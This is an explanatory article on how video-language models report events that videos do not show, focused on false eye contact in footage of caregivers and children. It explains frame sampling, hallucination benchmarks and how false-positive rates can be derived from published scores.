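# False reports of events in video by vision-language models, including eye contact that did not happen

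## What video-language models are and what counts as a false event

A video-language model is a program that takes frames from a video, sometimes with the sound, and a written question or instruction, and answers in text. Its answers sometimes include events that the video does not show. Suppose a mother holds a toy beside her cheek, and her daughter looks at the toy but never at her mother's face. If the model reports that the two make eye contact, it has reported a false event.

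That clip is an illustration, but researchers have recorded similar errors. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested models on clips of about twelve seconds showing young children with adults or other children. In one clip, two people look at some other children who are reading a book aloud. The nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote that the two were sitting on the floor and that one was looking at the other. It described the people and the floor correctly but got the gaze wrong, and a reader without the video would have had no reason to doubt the sentence.

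### From video to text

The first step, sampling frames, discards most of the video. Ordinary footage has 24 or more frames a second. Google's Gemini models sample one frame a second by default, and Google warns that fast action may lose detail at that rate. Some recent Gemini versions can instead move about the timeline and load chosen stretches at other frame rates. Testers also choose how many frames to supply. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test built around video editing, Qwen3-VL received two frames a second and GPT-5 received one, while InternVL3.5 received 32 frames regardless of the video's length. For a five-minute video, that is one frame about every nine seconds. A glance that starts and ends between two sampled frames never reaches the model, so any description of it is inferred from the frames on either side.

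Next, a vision encoder, a neural network trained on images, divides each frame into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. InternVL3.5 uses frames of 448 by 448 pixels and patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 32 by 32 patches. If a face takes up a tenth of the frame's width, it is about 45 pixels, or three patches, wide. An eye is roughly a fifth as wide as a face, so it is about nine pixels wide, less than one patch. Any visible difference between a look at the mother's eyes and a look at the toy beside them has to fit within that small area.

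The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a small network that compresses each two-by-two block of patch codes into a single visual token, a code in the format the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model also receives the time of each group of frames as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds".

Many models also merge frames with each other at this stage. In *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) inspected 16 open models and found that eight, including Qwen3-VL, encode every two frames as one grid of tokens. The merging is close to plain addition, because in all eight the weights that respond to the difference between the two frames are less than a tenth the size of those that respond to their sum. When the sampled frames were more than two seconds apart, swapping the two frames of a pair, or replacing both with their average, changed accuracy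 by no more than 0.6 percentage points on the two models they tested. If a child faces her mother in one frame of a pair and has turned away in the other, such a model receives something like a double exposure of the two, though the study did not test gaze.

The computation needed to process video limits how much detail a model receives. Qwen3-VL converts 32 frames into about 3,000 visual tokens. Google's developer guide *Media resolution* lists defaults for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 of 70 tokens for a video frame and 1,120, or 16 times as many, for a still image. Much of the evidence on eye contact comes from photographs or single frames, and a model that reads gaze fairly well in a photograph may do worse when the same scene is one frame of a video.

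Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens, the times and the question as one long sequence, and produces the answer piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $Q$ for the question and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the pieces of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

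$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid V,Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid V,Q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Each word a model generates depends on the video, the question and the preceding words, and the influence of each varies from word to word. After "mother and daughter smile and make", the words "eye contact" are likely from the text alone. The generation process has no step that checks a finished sentence against the frames. A model's prior is what the model expects before it uses the visual evidence, and this prior comes from its training data.

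### False events, missed events and matters of opinion

A false event is one that the model reports but the video does not show, and a missed event is the reverse. Both definitions depend on what the footage shows, not on what happened during filming. If a mother has her back to the camera, she and her daughter may well have been looking at each other, but a model that reports eye contact has still reported a false event. No description mentions everything, so an omission counts as a miss only if someone asked about the event or included it in a list fixed beforehand.

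Neither term applies to a disputed interpretation. Two attentive viewers can watch the same smile and disagree about whether "she seems happy" is true, with nothing in the video to settle it. Because experts debate overall judgements of engagement, Huynh and colleagues avoid relying on them and ask about smaller things, such as who looked at whom and who responded to what. Many sentences combine an observable event with an interpretation. In "She responds warmly", whether she responded can be checked against the video, but whether she did so warmly often can't.

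Researchers usually call false events hallucinations. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to January 2026, defines a video hallucination as fluent and plausible text that contradicts what can be observed in the video. It divides these errors into two kinds. In dynamic distortion, the video contains evidence for the claim, but the model gets the order, duration, number or identity wrong. In content fabrication, there is no such evidence, and the claim comes from learned associations or from the soundtrack. In the survey's example, a model reports that a person stands up. This is distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, and fabrication if the person never moves between sitting and standing.

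Four kinds of false event matter most in social scenes. An invented event has no basis in the footage, such as a reported wave from a child whose hands stay in her lap. An invented reaction is a made-up response to a real action. For example, a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere, but the model reports that she reaches for it. A wrong-person error attributes a real action to somebody else, such as the father's laugh to the mother. A wrong-time error places a real action too early or too late, which can make a response look like a cause.

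In the survey's terms, invented events and reactions are fabrications, and errors about who did something or when are distortions. Eye contact is harder to classify. If the child glances at her mother's face two seconds into the video and the mother glances at the child's face at five seconds, "They look at each other" is a distortion, because it merges two real looks that happened at different times. If the child only ever looks at the toy, the same sentence is a fabrication. The distinction helps when looking for causes, but a count of false events has to include both.

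### Who is looking at what

Mutual gaze means that two people look at each other's faces at the same moment. In one-way looking, one person looks at the other's face while the other looks somewhere else. Shared attention means that two people look at the same third thing. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) asks models separate questions about mutual gaze, whether one person looks at another's face, and shared attention, using single frames and giving the position of each head. When the mother in the opening scene watches her daughter's face, that is one-way looking. If she turns her eyes to the toy, the scene becomes shared attention, but neither case is mutual gaze.

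The definition refers to faces because eye contact in the strict sense is rare and very hard to measure. Rogers, Speelman and colleagues (2018), in *Using dual eye tracking to uncover personal gaze patterns during social interaction*, fitted pairs of adults with eye-tracking glasses for four-minute conversations. The pairs looked at each other's faces simultaneously for 63% of the conversation, in episodes averaging 2.2 seconds, and at each other's eyes simultaneously for 12%, in episodes averaging 0.36 seconds. Students in a separate group, asked after similar conversations, estimated that they had made eye contact 72% of the time. Mayrand, Capozzi and Ristic (2023), in *A dual mobile eye tracking study on natural eye contact*, likewise found that pairs spent little time looking at each other's eyes simultaneously. Often, one person looked at the other's eyes while the other looked at their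 mouth, or both looked at each other's mouths. People evidently use "eye contact" in a looser sense, and mutual gaze is the closest measurable equivalent.

Eye contact is still hard for a model to detect. At one frame a second, a 2.2-second episode yields two or three frames, and a 0.36-second meeting of eyes has about a one-in-three chance of yielding any. Models are generally less accurate on brief events. When Huynh and colleagues asked models what happened at a given moment in a clip, median accuracy was about 44% for actions shorter than a second and about 60% for those of five seconds or more. Human accuracy on these questions was 95%. The eyes also occupy few pixels, and a model can rely on something larger. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that models relied more on the direction of the head than on the appearance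 of the eyes in photographs of people looking at objects on a table. A head turned toward a toy beside a face is also turned roughly toward the face, so a model that relies on head direction could mistake a look at the toy for a look at the face.

Detecting eye contact also requires judging two people's gaze at once. If a model judged each person's gaze correctly nine times in ten, and its errors were independent, it would have both right only 81% of the time. Footage of parents and infants also contains many near misses, in which an adult looks at a child who is busy with something else. In the toy play recorded for *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, parents looked at their infant's face in over a third of frames, while infants rarely looked at the parent's. The younger infants in *Who Leads and Who Follows?* looked at toys about ten times a minute and at their mothers about three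 times.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A yes-or-no question about an event has four possible outcomes, and their proportions depend on how common the event is. For mothers and twelve-month-old infants, *Face to face interactions in chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) and human (Homo sapiens)* gives a median of 1.9 episodes of mutual gaze a minute and a median length of 1.5 seconds. Multiplying two medians is rough, but it suggests something near three seconds in every minute, or 5% of the time. Take, then, 1,000 frames at random from such footage, 50 of them with mutual gaze, and an imaginary model that gives these answers:

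| | Mutual gaze present | Mutual gaze absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 40 (correct yes) | 95 (false event) |
| Model answers no | 10 (missed event) | 855 (correct no) |

The usual measures are different fractions of the same four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | correct yes ÷ all cases with the event | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Precision | correct yes ÷ all yes answers | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |
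| False positive rate | false events ÷ all cases without the event | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% |
| Prevalence | cases with the event ÷ all cases | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| Positive prediction rate | all yes answers ÷ all cases | 135 ÷ 1,000 = 13.5% |
| Accuracy | all correct answers ÷ all cases | 895 ÷ 1,000 = 89.5% |

The model is 89.5% accurate even though it reports mutual gaze nearly three times as often as it occurs, and 70% of those reports are false. Its accuracy is high because most of its correct answers are the 855 easy noes. A program that always answered no would score 95% without finding a single instance. Accuracy also counts false events and misses equally, so a model with 200 false events and 50 misses gets the same score as one with those numbers reversed.

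Precision has a trap of its own, since it depends on prevalence. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and prevalence $p$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

Many tests contain equal numbers of cases with and without the event. On such a test, the same imaginary model, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision of 89%. The precision differs only because the proportion of frames without the event is different.

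Researchers often combine precision and recall in one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. On a test where half the correct answers are yes, a program that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.67. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same result when they gave Qwen3-VL the question and the head positions but no image. It answered yes to 91% of the questions about mutual gaze and got an F1 of 0.69. These figures imply that it answered yes in about 97% of the cases with mutual gaze and about 85% of the cases without it.

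Comparing the positive prediction rate with the prevalence, here 91% against 50%, reveals this kind of yes-bias, but it can miss other failures. If a model reported mutual gaze in 50 of the 1,000 frames above and all 50 reports were false, its positive prediction rate would still match the prevalence.

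## How invented events are measured

### Paired questions

Scoring answers in pairs reveals when a model says yes the right number of times but to the wrong clips. VideoHallucer, a benchmark that Yuxuan Wang and colleagues released in 2024, has 1,800 yes-or-no questions about 948 videos. Each pair has a basic question about something the video shows, to which the right answer is yes, and a second question about something it does not show, to which the right answer is no. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. For the clip in which a daughter looks at a toy beside her mother's face, a pair could be "Does the daughter look at the toy?" and "Does the daughter look at her mother's face?"

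A program that says yes to everything gets the basic question right and its partner wrong in every such pair, so it scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs. Flipping a coin also scores 50% on single questions on average, but it gets both questions right in a quarter of the pairs. A program that ignores both video and question and says yes with probability $a$ gets both right with probability $a(1-a)$, which is never more than 25%. For a model with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the paired score is at least $r-f$ and at most the smaller of $r$ and $1-f$.

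Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*, ran five open systems on VideoHallucer, with these results in percent:

| System | Basic questions right | Partner questions right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| Video-R1 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.4 | 64.3 | 46.6 |
| VideoMind-7B | 76.3 | 64.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 49.6 |

The basic questions rank the five systems in exactly the opposite order to the pairs. EVA, a 2026 system that first searches for the relevant part of a video and then examines it, has the highest recall, so it would look like the best of the five on a test without negative cases. But it also answers yes to 54% of the questions about things that are not in the video.

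Older models did worse. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports paired scores of 28% for Video-LLaVA-7B and 26% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, barely better than random guessing. It also reports 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 50% in the table, so a two-point gap between models in different papers means little.

Under paired scoring, a model gains nothing by answering yes to every question, but it can sometimes get a pair right from the differences in wording alone. *ARGUS*, by Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a subset of the VideoHallucer pairs without any video. The model got 32.5% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy in one category of question was 61%. Presumably some of the absent events are so implausible that a model can reject them without the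 video.

### Matched and altered videos

One way to measure invented events is to ask the same question about different videos. *VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) contains 5,002 videos, paired to be similar in meaning but visually different, because visual encoders often fail to tell such videos apart. Its questions cover actions, the order of events and changes of scene. GPT-4o, the best of ten models on the yes-or-no questions about actions, got 81% right, and people got 95%. Most models scored at least 20 points higher when they could choose the action from a list. A list includes the true action, so the model can compare the options, whereas a yes-or-no question may mention only a similar but wrong action. Tests of eye contact will probably show the same effect, so models may well do better on "Is she looking at the toy, the face or elsewhere?" than on "Is she looking at the face?"

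*MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the concern that models infer an action from the objects in view. It contains 1,200 videos, each 2 to 36 seconds long, covering 20 actions. For every action, some videos show the action, some show its opposite, and some show neither being completed. For example, a person rolls up a sheet of paper, unrolls one, or just rests a hand on it. The model answers two questions about each video and must get both right.

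Of the eleven open models Kong and colleagues tested, one, VideoLaVIT, almost always answered yes. It got 99.6% of the questions with the answer yes right and none of the questions with the answer no, so its average accuracy was 48% and its paired accuracy was 0%. The best paired accuracy of any model was 33.5%. In a preliminary trial, the researchers played 100 clips forwards, backwards and as a frozen frame, and no model answered correctly for all three versions of even one clip. These were models from 2023 and 2024 with about seven billion parameters, and their scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it applies directly to gaze. The clips could show a head turning to a face, turning away from it, or starting to turn and stopping short.

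Kong and colleagues report a "False Positive Ratio", which is the share of a model's wrong answers that are "yes". It is easy to misread because it measures the direction of the errors, not how common they are. A model that made only one mistake in a thousand questions would score 100% if that mistake was a wrong "yes".

Real paired videos usually differ in the room, the light or the camera angle as well as the event, so Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated their pairs for *No Place to Hide*. A language model wrote short stories in which one action could be swapped for another, such as a woman choosing a dress or folding it. An image generator and an image editor produced matching starting pictures, and a video generator animated them. Human reviewers removed pairs in which the background drifted or the difference was unclear. The final set has 2,000 videos of 15 seconds each and 11,523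 questions.

The main score for yes-or-no questions combines two strict measures. One requires the right answer to a question on both videos of a pair, and the other requires right answers to all the questions about a video. Among the models tested were several from early 2026 (all figures in percent, except the last column, which is in percentage points):

| | Combined score | False positives | Yes answers above or below the true share |
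|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 27.0 | 29.2 | +11.0 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 55.4 | 15.9 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.3 | 9.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.4 | 11.7 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9 | 11.4 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8 | 10.1 | −0.9 |
| People | 74.3 | 9.3 | +4.4 |

The yes-bias has nearly disappeared in the 2026 models, which answer yes about as often as they should. The best of them produce hardly more false positives than people do. The models still trail people on the combined score, so most of the remaining gap is not due to yes-bias. Claude Opus 4.6 has the fewest false positives of these models but a middling combined score, because accuracy depends on more than rarely inventing events.

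These results don't establish how accurately the same models report a glance, because the videos in each pair differ in large ways, such as what someone's hands do with a dress, and the reviewers kept only clear cases. Generated video may also contain oddities that filmed video does not.

### Free descriptions

People often ask a video-language model simply to describe what happens in a video. To test these descriptions, Rawal and colleagues used 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, each with a detailed human description averaging 477 words. GPT-4o checks the model's description sentence by sentence. It classes each sentence as a summary, a visual description or an action, and judges whether the human description supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Each unsupported sentence adds a penalty of 1, and two real actions described in the wrong order add 0.1. A separate omission penalty uses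 the same procedure in reverse, checking each sentence of the human description against the model's description. It is needed because a model that wrote nothing would receive no penalty for invented events.

Of 23 models from 2024 and early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest invention cost, 41, with an omission cost of about 60. A version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video trained on preferences between answers had a similar invention cost, 45, but an omission cost of 85, apparently because it had learned to leave out whatever it was unsure of. Across all the models, though, the two costs had a correlation of 0.65, as weaker models tended to both invent more and leave out more.

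The more recent figures are no better, although they come from small models. Gong and colleagues measured invention costs between 51 and 66 and omission costs between 82 and 84 for the five systems in the VideoHallucer table. When Rawal and colleagues raised the number of frames from 2 to 64 on 50 of the videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash's invention cost fell by 10 points, while Qwen2.5-VL first improved and then got worse.

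It is tempting to read a cost of 41 as "41% of the sentences are false", but the formula does not support that. If a description has $n$ sentences, of which $d$ are supported sentences about actions, then

$$\text{invention cost}=100\times\frac{\text{observed cost}}{(n-d)+0.1\cdot\frac{d(d-1)}{2}}.$$

Suppose a model writes ten sentences, of which three have no support, three are supported visual descriptions, and four are supported actions in the right order. The observed cost is 3 and the denominator is 6 + 0.6, so the invention cost is 45, although only 30% of the sentences lack support. Some of the unsupported sentences may be true. If the model mentions the mother's green cardigan and the human describer did not, that sentence raises the invention cost as much as an invented embrace would.

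The penalty for order also suits social scenes poorly. If a child waves and then her mother smiles, a model that reverses the two events also reverses who responded to whom, but the penalty is 0.1, a tenth of the penalty for the cardigan.

A model that answers yes-or-no questions about a video correctly may still describe the video inaccurately. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision-7B confirms that a clip contains one chameleon, then describes two. A yes-or-no question names the event, so the model only has to check it. When the model writes a description, it selects the events itself, influenced by what it has already written.

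Descriptions also contain many more claims. ARGUS makes about 19 checks per video, while the earlier benchmarks use one or two questions. If a model were right about each claim 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 38% of its 19-claim descriptions would be error-free. A fixed list of questions also cannot catch an invented event that nobody thought to ask about.

In the results of Gong and colleagues, even the ranking of models changes between benchmarks. EVA came last of the five on VideoHallucer's pairs but had the second-lowest invention cost on ARGUS. A model's result on questions about eye contact, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about the eye contact it will report unprompted.

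### Tracing an error to a place, a time or a sound

All these scores count errors without showing where in the video they occur. *Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds locations to 10,000 test items on 4,974 videos. Annotators marked the first and last frames of the relevant part of the video and drew boxes around the relevant objects. The items cover 14 kinds of error on three levels: what is in the picture, what changes over time, and what a viewer must infer. GPT-4o wrote misleading wrong answers for each kind.

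The best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, averaged 80%, compared with 95% for people. It scored 94% on where things are, 76% on actions and 64% on changing attributes such as speed and direction of movement. Following a head as it turns belongs in the last two categories.

Accuracy on such items still counts right answers reached in the wrong way. Gong and colleagues checked the evidence behind correct answers from three video systems and found that the video did not support between 42% and 65% of those answers.

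Another experiment directly varied which stretch of a long video EVA used to answer each of 2,522 questions. The median video lasted 26 minutes, and the median stretch containing the answer lasted 10 seconds. EVA answered 29% of questions correctly from a random stretch of the right length, 34% from the stretch it found itself, and 47% from the correct stretch. Removing frames from the correct stretch lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing them with frames from elsewhere in the same video lowered it more. So in an hour of family play, a model could report false eye contact by correctly recognizing a real look from the wrong minute. Finding the right moment matters much less on short clips.

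*EGOILLUSION* (Seth, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 8,000 questions about 1,400 first-person videos, many of them about sounds as well as actions. Some questions contain a false premise, such as why the person left a hat that never appears. Others attach a real action to an object that is in view but that nobody touches, or change the order of events. The best model, a 2024 version of Gemini, got 59% right, while people got 86%. On recognising sounds, Gemini got 53%. When Gemini and the open model MiniCPM got a closed question wrong, they had usually answered yes.

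Seth and colleagues' second trick can be adapted to social scenes by asking about a person who is present but whom nobody looks at. In first-person footage, the camera rarely shows the wearer's face, so half of the evidence for mutual gaze is missing. The questions also leave out speech, even though speech in a family recording may make a model more likely to report a look.

### Judges, human and otherwise

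Descriptions need a judge to score them, unlike yes-or-no answers. In ARGUS, the judge is GPT-4o, which is given two texts but not the video. Rawal and colleagues had people check its decisions and found 91% agreement, with most disagreements about fine visual details, a category that includes gaze. They also replaced GPT-4o with four other language models, and the resulting rankings of video models correlated with the original at 0.92 or higher. This supports the ranking more than the judgment of any single sentence, because the judges may make the same mistakes.

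Whether 91% accuracy is enough depends on how common false sentences are. Suppose the judge errs on 9% of true sentences and 9% of false ones. If 450 of 1,000 sentences are false, it flags 459, which is almost the correct total. If only 50 are false, it correctly flags about 45 of them and wrongly flags 86 true ones. The measured rate is then 13% instead of 5%, and two thirds of the flagged sentences are actually true. A judge that was adequate for the models of 2024 can therefore be too inaccurate for better models, or for an event as rare as false eye contact. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) introduces VidHalLoc, a benchmark for testing these detectors.

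Human labels have the same weakness. When reviewers cross-checked 1,000 EgoIllusion items, Seth and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The answers of the three people who supplied the human score correlated at only 0.58. Luo and colleagues found that people scored 98% or more on objects and colours but about 90% on actions and the order of events. Some of that gap must come from carelessness, but some probably comes from events that are hard to judge.

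Errors in the labels limit how well any model can score. If 50 of 1,000 frames show mutual gaze, and the human coder overlooks ten of them and wrongly marks ten near misses, a model that makes no mistakes will score 80% on both precision and recall. Unless researchers also compare one coder with another, readers can't tell how much of a reported false positive rate is due to the model.

Most benchmark builders remove ambiguous cases. Kong and colleagues had at least two annotators check each clip and dropped the ambiguous ones, and Luo and colleagues discarded ambiguous questions. This gives clean labels, but the scores apply only to clear cases, and gaze in natural footage is often unclear. For example, a child's eyes may move from a toy toward her mother's face, but she blinks, the clip ends, or the only sampled frame shows her partway through the movement. One coder might then record a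 look at the mother while another records only a turn of the head.

Whether an unfinished event counts as having happened is a matter of definition, so the rule should be set before anyone sees the model's output. Kong and colleagues treat an unfinished action as one that did not happen. The same rule for gaze would count a look only once it reaches the face. Two coders can then label each clip independently, and the clips on which they still disagree can form a third group with its own results. Treating those clips as containing no event would inflate the number of false events, and dropping them would overstate how well the model will perform in use.

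### What a test of false social events needs

The first requirement is negative controls, which are clips where the event does not happen. Randomly chosen clips without eye contact are mostly easy, as when two people face opposite walls. Useful controls include near misses, such as a toy held beside the face, a one-way look, two people watching the same object, or a turn that stops short. The number of clips also matters, because even if a model makes no false reports in $n$ independent negative clips, its true false positive rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, researchers need about 300 negative clips without an error.

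Hard controls show what confuses a model, but they exaggerate how often it will be wrong in ordinary footage. To estimate that rate, researchers need a second set of negatives, drawn at random from the kind of video they mean to analyse, and a realistic prevalence for the event. At EVA's error rates on VideoHallucer, precision would be 62% on a balanced test and 8% for an event present in 5% of cases. EVA would probably do better on ordinary footage, because VideoHallucer's negatives are deliberately tricky.

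Researchers should report false events and missed events separately, with the counts behind them. A model that never mentioned eye contact would have a false positive rate of zero. Similarly, the cautious version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video would look better than it is if judged by invention cost alone. Counting missed events in free descriptions requires a checklist that the coders complete beforehand.

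Last, the model should answer the same questions without the video. GPT-4o's result on VideoHallucer pairs and Qwen3-VL's answers about mutual gaze without an image show how much a model can answer from the wording alone, so only improvement over this run is evidence that the model is using what the video shows. Another run could use a different clip of the same people in the same room, without eye contact. If the model reports eye contact just as often there, its reports are based on the setting rather than on where people are looking.

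## False eye contact: how often it is reported and which cues produce it

The most detailed test of eye contact uses single frames taken from video. For *Eyes on VLM*, Wang and colleagues built the EyeVLM benchmark from two video collections with human labels of where people are looking. VideoAttentionTarget has 1,331 clips from 50 YouTube shows, and ChildPlay has 401 short videos of children, many of them with adults. The model is given a frame and the positions of two heads, and it returns the probability that the two people are looking at each other. A probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. Half of the cases show mutual gaze.

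The test cases are clearer than ordinary footage because Wang and colleagues excluded heads that appeared small and frames close to the start or end of a look, when someone's eyes may be moving. The negative cases are a sample of pairs who were not looking at each other, so they presumably include both near misses and easy cases. The full VideoAttentionTarget test has 3,748 questions about mutual gaze, but it asks about each pair in both orders, so the 1,874 questions with the answer yes come from only 937 pairs.

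### Scores on single frames

To limit the cost, Wang and colleagues ran the commercial models on a subset of 1,000 questions, 500 with each answer. None of the general models had extra training for the task. The specialist gaze model, MTGS, estimates the point each person is looking at, and those points determine its answer about mutual gaze. The last column gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction of one person's gaze in a separate test on photographs.

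| | Mutual gaze, F1 | One-way looking, F1 | Error in gaze direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTGS (specialist) | 0.902 | 0.847 | 11.0° |
| ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking | 0.879 | 0.769 | 22.4° |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.850 | 0.802 | 16.4° |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.832 | 0.690 | 24.3° |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.804 | 0.706 | 29.9° |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.767 | 0.694 | 25.1° |
| Always answering yes | 0.667 | 0.667 | |

The F1 scores look high partly because a program that always answers yes gets 0.667. Even so, the two commercial models score close to the specialist on mutual gaze. The study gives no error margins, and many frames come from the same shows, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two models may be due to chance.

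A model that scores higher on mutual gaze does not always estimate gaze direction more accurately. ChatGPT scores higher than Gemini on mutual gaze but has a larger error in gaze direction, and every general model is much closer to the specialist on mutual gaze than on direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use information about social situations to make up for weak geometry. They did not test this, but it would explain how a model can be right about eye contact without working out where anyone's eyes are pointing.

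The experiment with prompts fits the same explanation. On the full VideoAttentionTarget test, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.794 with a plain question, 0.749 when the prompt invited it to reason step by step, 0.768 when the prompt listed the steps, and 0.756 when the prompt included two worked examples. On the photographs, the prompt with worked examples cut the model's error in gaze direction from 48.5° to 30.7°, but these better estimates of where one person was looking did not lead to better answers about mutual gaze.

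On ChildPlay, which is closer to family footage, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.769 and MTGS 0.862. Another specialist, Gaze-LLE, scored 0.692 in its smaller version and 0.794 in its larger one, so training only on gaze does not guarantee an advantage with children. *VL4Gaze* (2025), a second benchmark, also found that even large general models struggle to work out where people are looking without training for that task.

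### From F1 to a false positive rate

An F1 score does not say how often a model reports eye contact that is not there. For Qwen3-VL-8B, though, Wang and colleagues also published the positive prediction rate on the full VideoAttentionTarget test. The model answered yes in 66.8% of cases, although only 50% showed mutual gaze. Together the two figures are enough to recover the false positive rate. If $T$ is the share of all cases that are correct yes answers, $Y$ the positive prediction rate and $p$ the prevalence, then

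$$F_1=\frac{2T}{Y+p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\frac{0.794\times(0.668+0.5)}{2}=0.464.$$

Correct yes answers therefore make up 46.4% of all cases, and false ones make up 20.4%. Since half of the cases have mutual gaze and half do not, recall is about 93% and the false positive rate is about 41%.

In ordinary footage, where most pairs are not looking at each other most of the time, false reports at that rate would far outnumber true ones. If mutual gaze occurred in 10% of cases, the model would report it in about 46%, and only about 20% of those reports would be true. If it occurred in 5%, the rough figure for mothers with twelve-month-old infants, the model would still report it in about 43%, and about one report in nine would be true.

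These calculations use published figures and assume that the recall and false positive rate carry over to other footage, which may not be true. Ordinary video contains many easy negatives, which would lower the false positive rate. It also contains the small heads and half-finished looks that Wang and colleagues removed, which would probably raise it.

Accepting only Qwen3-VL-8B's most confident reports of mutual gaze would not help much. Its precision is 0.69 at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and its average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, is only 0.731. Many of its false reports therefore have about the same confidence as its true ones.

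For the commercial models, F1 alone does not allow the same calculation, because many combinations of recall and false positive rate give the same score. It does set limits. On a balanced test with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}.$$

With an F1 of 0.879, ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0%, if it finds 78% of the real cases of mutual gaze, to 28%, if it finds all of them. If its recall were 90%, its false positive rate would be about 15%, and at a prevalence of 10% about 40% of its reports of mutual gaze would be true. The false positive rate could be as high as 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22% for the specialist. Because these ranges overlap, the published scores cannot establish which of the three reports the least false eye contact.

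### Answers without the image

Without the image, Qwen3-VL-8B answers yes to 91% of the questions about mutual gaze, so the 41% could come from a bias toward yes, from misread visual evidence, or from both. Wang and colleagues gave the same text, including the question and the head coordinates, to Qwen3-8B, a language model from the same family with no visual training, and it answered yes to only 6%. The wording therefore does not lead every language model to favor yes. Something in the vision-language model's training must have given it this bias, although the two models may differ in more than their visual training.

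Adding the image lowers the false positive rate from about 85% to 41%, but recall only from 97% to 93%. The model is therefore using visual evidence, which prevents about half of the false reports it would otherwise make.

The other half cannot be assumed to be leftover yes-bias, because a model's default without evidence is a poor guide to its errors with evidence. On one-way looking, the same model answered yes to 90% of questions without the image, almost the same default as for mutual gaze, but to 55% with the image, close to the correct 50%. On shared attention, adding the image raised yes answers from 59% to 69%. The image-free run is also unusual because the prompt tells the model to analyse an image that is not there.

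Large commercial models may not have the same default answer as an eight-billion-parameter model. On the generated videos in *No Place to Hide*, the best models of early 2026 answered yes about as often as yes was the correct answer. Nobody seems to have published a test that asks those models about mutual gaze without showing them an image.

Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on one-way looking also suggest that it judges the pair as a whole when it reports mutual gaze, perhaps from the way two people are sitting or facing. By the same calculation, its recall on one-way looking is about 73% and its false positive rate about 36%. If the model judged each person's look separately and its errors were independent, it would falsely report mutual gaze in 13% of cases where neither person was looking at the other (0.36 × 0.36), and in 26% of cases where one of them was (0.73 × 0.36). Its actual rate of false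 reports is 41%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions use different pairs and frames.

A smaller part of the problem may be that the model sometimes selects the wrong people. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether a box in the frame contained a head, it answered yes for about 18% of the boxes without one, most of them close to somebody's head.

### Head direction in place of gaze

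The best-supported visual explanation is that models judge gaze by the direction of the head and neglect the eyes. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?*, began with 900 photographs of a woman sitting at a table with two, three or four objects on it. They asked 111 models which object she was looking at. Random guessing would get about 42% right, and 94 of the models did not do significantly better. OpenAI's o1, among the best, got 50%, while a group of 59 people got 89%.

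In most photographs the head and the eyes point the same way, so low scores alone don't show which cue a model is using. For the final version of the study, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues took 1,360 new photographs, controlling head and eye direction separately. In some, the man at the table turned his head toward the object he was looking at. In others, he turned his head toward one object and his eyes toward another. In the rest, he looked at the object however he liked.

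In this last, natural condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 64% of the time with two objects (guessing would give 50%), 46% with three (33%) and 31% with four (25%). People scored 94%, 88% and 76% on the earlier photographs, which were about equally hard.

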